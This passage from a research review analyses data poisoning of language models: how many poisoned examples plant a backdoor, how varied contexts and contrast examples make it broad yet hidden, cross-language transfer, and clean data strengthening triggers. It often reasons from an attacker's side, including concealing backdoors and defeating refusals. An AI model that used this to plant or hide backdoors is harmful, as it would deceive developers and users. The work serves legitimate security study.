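The fraction of poisoned data was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor took hold. It did so in 22 of the 48 runs with 25–35% poison, but in only 6 of the 17 runs with 35–45%. Nearly all the runs with more than 55% poison succeeded, but every run had at least 795 clean conversations, so a fraction that high also meant more than 970 poisoned ones. The results support the view that the number of poisoned conversations decides whether the backdoor takes hold, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning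 experiments of Souly and colleagues.

Even well over 1,000 poisoned examples did not guarantee success. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in random seed, had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure how well each model fitted its data, were almost identical. Pallakonda and colleagues decline to estimate the probability of success at any particular count because they ran so few seeds per combination.

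More clean data made the backdoor less likely to activate without its trigger. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of 36 ran the command on at most 2% of untriggered requests when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. The median false positive rate among installed backdoors was 94% with 795 clean conversations and 0.3% with 3,181.

The clean conversations served as contrast examples, with the same kinds of task and the same tools but an earlier date and no upload. When there were too few of them, a model could fit most of its data by always running the command. Unrelated clean data, such as recipes or history questions, might not keep the backdoor conditional as effectively. An attacker who controlled only part of the training data might have to supply the contrast examples too.

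These results don't show why the hidden tool call needed about 1,000 examples when Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. The tool call was a longer response with more parts, but its trigger was also subtler, because the model had to distinguish 2026 from other recent years. The models, training methods and success thresholds also differed. Hu and colleagues planted hidden commands too, but they did so during pretraining, which is another difference.

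### Complicated responses that need little data

Some responses that look complicated need few poisoned examples. In *BadReasoner* (2025), the backdoor made a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 think for longer than necessary, and a stronger trigger produced longer reasoning. About 20 poisoned examples for each trigger strength, or 60 for three strengths, were enough. More examples increased the difference in length. The model could already produce long reasoning, so it only had to learn when to produce more.

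A response can also change with every context and still follow a simple rule, such as copying text from the context. One attack in *MetaBackdoor* made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The poisoned examples used only ten system prompts, yet the model learned to reveal new ones.

Results are less consistent for backdoors that steer a conversation. *SpecGuard* (2026) kept the trigger fixed and varied the payload among a phishing message, bad security advice, insecure code and the promotion of a chosen brand in conversations about technology. The brand promotion had no set wording and appeared in only 44% of the conversations where it should have. That suggests open-ended responses are harder to plant, but *SpecGuard* studied detection, and the result doesn't show whether more poisoned examples would have raised the figure.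 More data may not fix every weak payload, since Das and colleagues found it hard to make answers more positive about a subject with either token or topic triggers, even though their attacker controlled all of the training and could use high poison fractions.

### Comparing the counts

| Planted behaviour | Model and training stage | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, at three strengths (*BadReasoner*) | 7B, fine-tuning | About 20 per strength | Reasoning lengthens with trigger strength |
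| Fixed label for long inputs (*MetaBackdoor*) | Open chat models, fine-tuning | 90 | 91% average success |
| Gibberish after a fixed phrase (Souly and colleagues) | 600M–13B, pretraining | 250 documents; 100 failed | Perplexity rises by more than 200 |
| Fixed sentence after a tag (Keenan and colleagues) | 2B, fine-tuning | About 410 | 98% success |
| Fixed label when two words both appear (Huang and colleagues) | 7B, fine-tuning | 480, plus contrast examples | 100% success |
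| Hidden tool call from 2026 (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 4B, fine-tuning | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 | At least 90% success |
| Fixed sentence for software engineers (Keenan and colleagues) | 2B, fine-tuning | About 3,280 | 97% success |
| Fixed sentence when one secret number is high (Kaneko) | 7–9B, fine-tuning | 10,000 | 81–92% success |

These rows do not form a scaling law because the models, training stages, definitions of success and example sizes differ. The 250 pretraining documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, far more than a short question with a one-sentence answer. Some of the counts are also close to the minimum needed, while others are just the amount the researchers used.

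Kaneko's experiment with k strings is the best evidence on complexity, because the trigger grew while the payload, models and training procedure stayed the same. It shows that more complicated triggers can need more poisoned data. None of these experiments tested responses the same way, by changing only the payload and finding the smallest poison count that works for each payload.

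## Why variety matters more than volume for learning a general rule

An attacker using a two-phrase trigger can list the wrong rules a model might learn and write contrast examples to rule out each one. The attacker can't list them all when the behaviour is meant to carry over to unforeseen situations. Many rules will fit the poisoned examples, and some will produce different behaviour in those situations. More examples of the same kind don't help, because every rule that fits the old examples also fits the new ones.

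### Two rules and one training set

Suppose a model has to learn a function of two numbers from three examples:

- f(3, 7) = 5
- f(8, 12) = 10
- f(20, 24) = 22

The rule could be "add 2 to the first number" or "subtract 2 from the second". Both are right every time, because the second number is always 4 more than the first. For f(17, 5), though, one rule gives 19 and the other gives 3. Taking the average of the two numbers also fits the examples, and gives 11. In fact, for any weight w, the rule

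f(x₁, x₂) = w(x₁ + 2) + (1 − w)(x₂ − 2)

fits all three examples, since the two brackets are equal whenever the gap is 4. A million more pairs with a gap of 4 would reveal nothing about w. A single example with a different gap, such as f(17, 5) = 19, means that 19w + 3(1 − w) = 19, so w must be 1.

Underdetermination means that several rules fit the training examples equally well. Language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on those examples. Rules that fit equally well have the same error, so the error doesn't determine which one the model learns. That depends on other things, such as which rule is easier for training to reach and what the model had already learned.

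Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this example on Llama 3.1 8B in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned the model on 200 number pairs with a gap of 4, writing the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words. The model fitted this data but did not consistently follow either rule. On new pairs where the two rules disagreed, it followed the first 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

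Repetitive data makes training less likely to find the general rule, even though the rule fits that data just as well. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) found this effect in very small models. The researchers placed 100 artificial facts in text generated from ten templates and varied how many templates each fact appeared in. Across these conditions, each fact and each template appeared about equally often, so only the combinations changed. When a fact appeared in only one or two templates, the models recalled it almost perfectly in those templates. With two of the three kinds of template tested, the models failed to recall it in the other templates, even after longer training. With the third kind, in which facts always occupied the same positions in the text, low variety only delayed learning.

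Variety also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, an intermediate number of templates worked best, because the models trained on the most varied data had not yet learned the facts properly. Those models overtook the others later. An attacker limited to a few exposures might therefore do better with moderate variety than with the maximum.

### A million examples divided in different ways

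The string-replacement experiments mentioned earlier most clearly separate the effect of variety from that of volume. In *ONLY-IF*, the last of three versions of this work, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) gave models a replacement rule and a string of letters, and trained them to apply the rule to the first match. For example, replacing "iss" with "art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but only six layers, and they started with no knowledge of language. The researchers trained each model on a million examples, then tested it on 100,000 more, all with rules it had never seen.

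Models trained on fewer than 300 distinct rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,333 examples of each. Models trained on 1,000 rules with 1,000 examples of each did, as did models trained on far more rules with only a handful of examples of each. The total number of examples, N = C × S, was a million in every case, so the improvement came from increasing the number of rules (C) while reducing the number of examples of each (S).

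The exact threshold is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that models always fail below 300 rules, but elsewhere in the same paper they give 500 as the minimum for generalising. In the paper's first version, they describe a very sharp change at around 400. The safest reading is that these small models needed between 300 and 1,000 rules.

A plausible reason for such a sharp change is that a model can memorise a few rules separately, but a general procedure becomes the easier solution when there are many. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis of a related problem that is consistent with this. The simplified model it analyses can do no more than memorise its training tasks when their diversity is below a critical value, but handles new tasks efficiently when diversity is above it.

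Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained models on descriptions of 10,000 invented families. They then tested whether a model told that A is B's father could infer that B is A's son, for people it had never encountered. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 95% when the training data described each family in ten differently worded paragraphs instead of one. But this also made the total amount of text ten times larger, so we can't tell from this result alone how much of the gain came from variety.

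In one variant of Zhang and colleagues' task, the rule didn't apply in between 10% and 50% of examples, and the model had to return those strings unchanged. Models needed about 400 rules to learn this, whatever the share. With fewer rules, they copied every string unchanged, which gave them a perfect score whenever the rule didn't apply. A model that never learned its backdoor would have perfect selectivity for the same reason, so selectivity means little without the attack success rate.

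Zhang and colleagues also made some rules much more common than others. With 10,000 or more rules, this hardly mattered. With 1,000, accuracy on new rules fell steeply once the distribution became uneven enough. They suggest that rules making up less than 0.1% of the data had little effect on the model, so fewer than 500 of the rules were useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because 0.1% of a million examples is still 1,000, and in other runs a handful of examples per rule was enough.

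Varying the training strings helped, as did varying the rules. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, the letters to be replaced appeared between 1 and 20 times in each test string. Models trained on 500 rules scored at most 7% when those letters appeared the same number of times in every training string, but 62% when they appeared 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 200 rules, every model scored zero. More varied strings could therefore make up for some, but not all, of the missing variety in rules.

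### Examples that share a theme

The most important variant for poisoning used many rules that all resembled one another. Zhang and colleagues built three families of rules, based on repeated letters (such as "aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc"), and mirrored patterns ("abccbaabc"). They trained models on highly repetitive rules and tested them on less repetitive ones.

A model trained on one family could apply new rules that were just as repetitive, but its accuracy on less repetitive or unrestricted rules was always zero. Combining the repeated-letter and repeated-pattern families did not help, but models trained on all three families could also apply unrestricted rules. With all three families, 500 rules were too few and 5,000 were enough, whereas somewhere between 300 and 1,000 were enough when the training rules were unrestricted from the start.

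Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the number of training tasks and their spread separately. Each task was a hidden set of ten weights, and a model had to predict an answer from worked examples in its input. Each set of weights was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, so the researchers could control the spread by restricting training to tasks within a chosen angle of one point. They trained 480 models, with between 4 and 2,048 tasks and angles from 15° to 180°.

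Models trained on too few tasks only memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a small region of the sphere could solve new tasks from that region but not from elsewhere. When the region extended about 120° or more from its centre, models trained on many tasks could solve tasks anywhere on the sphere, including tasks unlike any they had trained on. In ten dimensions, a 120° region covers about 94% of the sphere. Training on half the sphere, an angle of 90°, was not enough.

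An attacker's examples are likely to share a theme because one person or one language model writes them, usually for a kind of task the attacker understands. For example, all the poisoned data used by Pallakonda et al. and Hu et al. concerned computing. A shared theme isn't a weakness if the attacker only wants the backdoor to work in similar settings. But if the behaviour has to work elsewhere, training on thousands of these examples may be as limited as training on thousands of rules from one family.

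The attacker may also not notice the problem. The single-family models passed tests on new rules from their own family, so they would have seemed to have learned the general rule if tested only on that family. A high context count would not show that they had learned it, because contexts can be counted loosely. The attacker would need to test the model on situations outside the theme.

### Larger, pretrained models

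Zhang and colleagues began extending their results to pretrained models, using harder tasks because such models can already replace strings. In one task, Llama-2-7B had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement with a simple cipher. It did better on new cases when its 40,000 training examples covered more rules. Mistral-7B, another open model, learned to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). With the total held at 50,000 examples, it also did better on new rules when it was trained on more distinct ones.

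The benefit was smaller for ordinary programming. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model for writing code, averaged 64.2% on coding tests after training on 20,000 coding examples. Replacing 2,000 of them with general instructions raised the score to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% it reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 gave almost no benefit. Variety from outside programming therefore helped only up to a point, without the sudden jump from failure to success seen in the small models.

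*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) showed more directly which rule a pretrained model had learned. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The instructions always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98% of ordinary test puzzles, but none when the instructions renamed the moves, for example as numbers.

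To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the model instructions with numbered moves but accepted only the original words as answers. It solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the new names. They then trained a model on examples that each used different, randomly chosen names for the moves. This model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names, and none on the test that accepted only the original words. Llama-3.1-8B behaved much the same way.

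The varied names did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, Qwen's success rate was 19% with fixed names and 9% with varied ones. Varying the names taught the model to read the names but not to plan further ahead. An attacker therefore needs to vary the poisoned data in the same ways that the unforeseen situations will differ.

A few well-chosen examples can matter more than thousands of ambiguous ones, even in much larger models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues had models assign trading crews to jobs, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a set of rules called the Charter. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the Charter also meant choosing the cheapest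 crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. A version first trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers instead chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) with ones where the motives conflicted and the cheapest crew won. The first model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The other 8,028 examples were compatible with either motive, so the 164 had a large influence. An attacker who knows which rival rule to eliminate may therefore need only a small number of examples. Such examples are less help against rival rules that the attacker hasn't thought of.

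Baines and colleagues distinguish underdetermination from poor coverage, where the examples leave out part of the desired behaviour. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example favoured the Charter, but together they demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five fully. It followed the other two 19% of the time without the earlier documents and 53% of the time with them, although the documents covered all seven. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

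Studies of AI agents broadly support variety, but they also show that the number of contexts is a crude measure of it. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of simulated training environments from zero to about 2,000 raised an average score from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. Adding environments may also have added training data, which could explain part of the gain. In *RLVE* (2025), training a small reasoning model across 400 environments improved it by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training improved it by only 0.49 points despite using more than three times as much computing power. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so the larger gain can't all be attributed to variety.

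In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work from images on up to 200 types of environment, keeping total compute fixed. Performance fluctuated as they added types, and sometimes got worse. A set of 30 environments, chosen to cover different abilities without conflicting, could beat all 200. For poisoned data, this suggests that a few contexts that differ in the right ways could work better than many that differ only superficially.

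### Why the thresholds don't carry over to poisoning

None of these experiments measured how many varied examples a backdoor needs. Poisoned data, like any other training data, can fit more than one rule, but the numbers from these experiments may not carry over to backdoors. The string-replacement models had to learn everything from their examples, including how to copy letters. An attacker usually poisons a model that already knows a great deal, or will by the end of pretraining.

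Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the variety required. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a pretrained model first memorised facts linked by a meaningless token. It then trained on 50 of these associations using one ordinary prompt, and reached 76% accuracy on facts left out of that second stage. The *MetaBackdoor* attack that needed only ten system prompts is an even closer comparison, because it also involves copying text from the input, which the model could already do.

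Sometimes training a behaviour in one context is enough for it to spread widely. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under a single fixed system prompt, to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins in every answer. When a model learned the goblin habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned goblins under many other prompts. When the training prompt was more distinctive, the habit sometimes appeared mostly under that prompt. Across all the behaviours, the closer the training prompt was to the model's default persona, the more widely the behaviour tended to spread.

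This limits the claim that broad behaviour needs varied contexts. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour, also limits it. However, the user's questions still varied in these experiments, and a model can mention goblins or produce gibberish without interpreting a new situation.

Prior knowledge can also work against the attacker. Training on the same 8,192 ambiguous decisions led a model to follow rules or to seek profit, depending on the text it had been trained on beforehand, and an outside attacker has little control over that text. A pretrained model also has many more concepts that could explain a set of examples. If the poisoned examples all show the assistant favouring one politician, they may fit "help this politician", "help this party" and "agree with the user" equally well, whereas a small model trained from scratch has none of these concepts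 to confuse.

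## What decides where a planted behaviour appears

Suppose every poisoned conversation in the German example asks for a soup recipe and contains the phrase "copper umbrella", and no clean conversation is about soup. The model could learn to answer in German whenever it sees the phrase, whenever someone asks about soup, or only when both happen. Under the first rule, it would also answer in German when a tax question contained the phrase. Under the second, it would do so for everyone who asked about soup, and the company would soon notice.

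The training data partly determines where a planted behaviour appears. A feature isn't necessary for the payload if some poisoned examples contain the payload without it, and it isn't sufficient if some clean examples have the feature without the payload. Varied poisoned examples tend to widen the range of situations in which the behaviour appears, while clean examples that share features with the poisoned ones tend to narrow it. Much of what the data leaves open depends on what the model already knows.

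### Tasks that the attacker never poisoned

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, that poisoning the data for some tasks can change a model's behaviour on others. They fine-tuned T5, an older language model from Google, to follow instructions. In one experiment, they trained on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, five of which contained poisoned examples that linked the name "James Bond" with positive labels. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 100 poisoned examples, on negative texts that mentioned James Bond from 13 datasets that were not in the training data. The model labelled 92.8% of these texts as positive.

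In a more ambitious attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The training data covered 756 tasks, and the test covered 119 tasks from categories absent from training. They kept the total number of poisoned examples (N) at 756 and varied the number of tasks those examples covered (C), so covering more tasks left fewer examples per task (S).

| Poisoned tasks (C) | Examples per task (S) | Fall in score when the trigger appears |
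|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0 points, depending on the run |

The unpoisoned model also lost points, at least partly because inserting the phrase made some of the reference answers wrong. Compared with that baseline, 756 poisoned examples in two tasks had almost no effect on new tasks, while the same number spread over 36 tasks did serious damage in every run. This is direct evidence that the diversity of contexts can determine whether a backdoor spreads when the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

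This tests unfamiliar contexts much more strongly than new examples of a poisoned task would. The makers of the task collection, not the researchers, also chose which tasks to hold out. But every task came from the same collection and used the same layout, a definition followed by two worked examples. The payload was also undemanding because, like the gibberish payload, it didn't require the model to interpret the context. The poisoned examples trained the model to repeat the trigger phrase, but it mostly broke down instead, with outputs that averaged two characters.

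Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, found almost the opposite pattern when they poisoned a single task. Their main experiments mixed ten poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks. Each poisoned example was a request for a poem, with no trigger phrase, and an answer that mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala. Across 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, the chosen content appeared in an average of 38.8% of new poems, but in only 0.47% of answers to 50 other tasks. Only the poisoned examples asked for poems, so the task itself became the trigger. If many of the other tasks called for short answers, the low figure may be partly because those answers had little room for a country's name.

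The payload could still generalise within the poisoned task. In one version, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years. The trained models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their poems had not appeared in the poisoned data. When the poisoned poems mentioned people's names instead, the models used only four to nine different names, mostly repeating two or three from the poisoned poems. Sun and colleagues suggest that years form a compact category that a model can extend from a few examples, whereas names are too numerous and varied.

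A similar payload can spread across tasks when the attacker aims for that. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a poisoned model learned to insert advertisements for an organisation called Gibble, and did so to some extent even in 50 tasks absent from its training. The researchers then trained a second model on the first one's outputs (distillation). The second model advertised Gibble in 73.6% of its answers to the tasks used for distillation, and its rate on unseen tasks was six times that of the first model. A plausible reason is that the first model's outputs contained advertisements across many tasks. If so, a poisoned model can generate some of the variety that the attacker did not supply.

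Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether backdoors spread between datasets of the same kind. They planted backdoors in six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 backdoored versions. One payload made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The strongest backdoor of this kind in each model succeeded on 22% to 82% of triggered requests, depending on the model. These backdoors remained effective on three collections of harmful requests that the researchers had not used in training or in choosing models.

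This is a test on new sources, in the grades set out earlier. It shows that the models had not just memorised the style of one dataset, but every test input was still a harmful request, and compliance was still the right response to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues briefly mention broader generalisation in a companion post. A model trained to label computer code "safe" when it saw a trigger also gave that label to text that wasn't code when the trigger was present.

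### Triggers that the attacker never used

A model can also respond to trigger phrases that were absent from the poisoned data. The poisoned examples for one ToxScreen backdoor referred to Joe Biden by phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The standard test phrase, "Joe Biden", never appeared in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model seems to have learned a category closer to "prominent American politician" than to "Joe Biden". The matching clean examples contained the same requests without a trigger phrase, so they did not train the model to distinguish Biden from other politicians.

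Some of that 97% has nothing to do with politicians, because poisoning had made this model easy to manipulate in general. In the refusal tests, the median string that wasn't a trigger got it to comply 53% of the time. However, Hughes and colleagues also measured how closely the model's internal refusal signal was tied to its parameters. Planted triggers weakened this link sharply, while most other strings that got past refusal did not. The phrases for Trump and Obama reduced it to between 14% and 22% of its normal strength, so they seem to have worked the same way as the planted trigger.

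Training a model on several similar triggers can make a backdoor respond to more inputs than training it on one trigger does. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to mislabel texts containing "James Bond". They then added triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", whose words had similar embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. They trained other models with extra triggers that were less similar.

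| Test phrase | "James Bond" only | With similar triggers | With dissimilar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "James" and "Bond" 20 tokens apart | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

Even the first model responded somewhat to half of its trigger, since an unrelated phrase produced the wrong label only about 20% of the time. The similar triggers barely changed how often the full phrase worked, but they made the backdoor depend much less on the phrase's exact form. The dissimilar triggers had little effect, so extra poisoned data alone doesn't explain the difference.

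Varied trigger examples therefore widen the range of triggers that activate a backdoor when the examples share something the model can treat as one category. Otherwise, the model may learn each trigger separately. In another experiment, Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted three unrelated triggers in one model, and each worked about as well as it did when planted alone.

### From one language to another

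Translation changes nearly every word of a context but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of what a model treats as the same trigger. In *TUBA* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. They poisoned 1,000 of the examples in one language, or in each of two, and tested the model with the trigger sentence translated into all 12.

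Backdoors planted in a single language transferred unevenly to others. When the researchers poisoned both Portuguese and Vietnamese, the model gave the planted reply 71.3% of the time on average. The rate was above 98% in several languages that had no poisoned examples, including English and Chinese. Poisoning two languages also doubled the number of poisoned examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from variety. Across their experiments, the backdoors transferred least to languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining data, such as German and Thai.

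Backdoors carried over between languages more completely in stronger models. He et al. fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data in French alone or Chinese alone, with a fifth of the examples poisoned. The model then refused triggered requests more than 99% of the time on average across the 12 languages. A topic (sport) and a name (Obama) also worked almost perfectly as triggers in languages other than the poisoned one.

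*Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) found much less transfer. Beniwal, Panda and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate the toxicity of texts in six languages. Of the 24,000 training examples, 1,000 were poisoned, all in one language. The trigger in their main comparison was the word "Google", which needs no translation. In Aya-8B, the backdoor worked on 54% to 98% of triggered texts in the poisoned language, but on at most 3.2% in any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor planted in Portuguese worked on 93% of triggered German texts and 71% of Spanish ones, but on less than 1% of Hindi ones.

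The three models were trained on the same kind of poisoned data, so the difference must come largely from the models. Beniwal and colleagues attribute it to the models' designs and the mix of languages in pretraining. So an attacker who doesn't know which model will be trained on the data can't predict from the data alone how widely a backdoor will work.

Language can also be the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that activates only when the input combines languages in a certain order, such as an English instruction followed by Chinese content. The training examples can thus affect whether a planted behaviour depends on language.

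### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. Researchers usually expect clean data to weaken a backdoor or leave it unchanged.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't visibly show it. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when an everyday question mentioned Michael,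 and never when the question didn't.

The longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when none or all of them were.

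In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occurred together, so either could have predicted the German-speaking teacher. The clean lists contained the task without the name or the trait, which left only the name as a predictor. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The answers also disappeared when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and replies. The clean data therefore had to resemble the poisoned data in everything except the trigger and the trait.

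The effect doesn't require subliminal learning. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples gave obsolete names for birds when the user was called Michael. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%.

A small image classifier shows most clearly how clean data affects a backdoor's spread to new contexts. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7. The other digits had correct labels and no patch. After training on 500 poisoned images, the classifier almost always classified patched 0s to 4s as 7s, but did so for only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this second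 rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

Before the clean images were added, the classifier could use the combination of a patch and a low digit. Afterwards it relied more on the patch alone, so the backdoor also worked on digits the attacker had never poisoned, without any new poisoned contexts.

Even with clean data, the models needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it started answering Michael in German. Gemma-3-4B could learn the behaviour without any clean data, but it needed about 50,000 poisoned lists. Once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean lists lowered the rate of the planted behaviour again.

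Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, which may seem to conflict with these results. One possible explanation is that their models always trained on plenty of ordinary text that resembled the poisoned documents but lacked the trigger, so adding more changed little.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation based on ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to data while penalising large weights. Let t be the part of the trait that the model assigns to the task, and g the part it assigns to the trigger. Poisoned examples contain the task and the trigger, so they push t + g towards 1. Clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so they push t towards 0.

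The penalty pulls both weights towards 0. It has the same effect as adding a imaginary examples that contain only the task and c that contain only the trigger, none of them showing the trait. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones that match the poisoned task exactly, training minimises

n_p × (1 − t − g)² + (a + n_c) × t² + c × g²

At the minimum, n_p × (1 − t − g) = (a + n_c) × t = c × g. An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the share of the trait that appears in the answer is g. Solving for it, and multiplying n_c by a number q to allow for clean data that matches less closely, gives

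g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q is 1 for an exact match and 0 for unrelated data. The model also assumes that a is much smaller than c. The task makes up far more of the input than one name does, so a small change in the task's weight is enough to fit the poisoned data, and the penalty favours small changes. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

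| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | Predicted share of the trait (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

Without matching clean data, g cannot exceed a/(a + c), however many poisoned examples there are. As the amount of matching clean data grows without limit, g approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), so its maximum depends on the number of poisoned examples.

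The formula reproduces the general pattern of the experiments but not all of the details. It can't explain why Gemma-3-4B eventually learned from poisoned lists alone. For closely matching data, it predicts that the best mixture is near 50% poisoned, but the measured peak was at 30%. It also leaves out the training algorithm, although the German answers never appeared when the researchers used a simpler one than usual. Apart from the image classifier, all the evidence comes from fine-tuning two small models, so it isn't clear whether the effect also occurs in pretraining or in much larger models.

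### Breadth and concealment

Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 90 poisoned examples gave a model a new persona whether or not the trigger was present. When the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples, the persona appeared only with the trigger. The pre-2026 conversations in the study by Pallakonda and colleagues similarly kept the hidden tool call conditional on its trigger.

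An attacker who wants a behaviour to be both broad and hidden therefore needs poisoned examples from varied contexts and contrast examples that keep the behaviour from appearing everywhere. These can work against each other. Contrast examples about Trump and Obama might have confined the ToxScreen backdoor to Biden, which would have made accidental discovery less likely but also limited the backdoor to fewer situations.

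Contrast examples don't guarantee concealment either. The ToxScreen training data included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, but two of the models with the strongest refusal backdoors still complied with 23% and 45% of untriggered harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues expect that a developer who saw such rates would not deploy the model.

Contrast examples can narrow a behaviour with respect to one feature while widening it with respect to another. Clean images of low digits taught the image classifier that a low digit alone did not justify the label 7. This tied the behaviour more closely to the patch, so it also appeared on other digits that had the patch.

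The cost of contrast examples depends on the condition. For a rare phrase, the developer's own data may supply them for free, because nearly all of it lacks the phrase and some of it will resemble the poisoned tasks. Near misses are much scarcer when the condition is a kind of situation, so the attacker may have to write them, as Lamerton and Roger did for their politically loyal models. If every poisoned example needed m contrast examples, the attacker would have to supply

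C × S × (1 + m)

examples in total. With 100 contexts, five poisoned examples for each, and two contrast examples for each poisoned one, that makes 1,500 instead of 500.

This may overstate how much data the attacker needs, because models can generalise from contrast examples too. The image classifier applied what it learned from clean low digits to other digits, and a language model might need contrast examples in only some of the poisoned contexts. None of these experiments measured how many contexts would need them. But an attacker can write contrast examples, like poisoned ones, only for situations they think of. In other situations, the model may fail to show the payload when the attacker wants it, or show it when they want it hidden.

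## Why planting a goal is harder than planting a response

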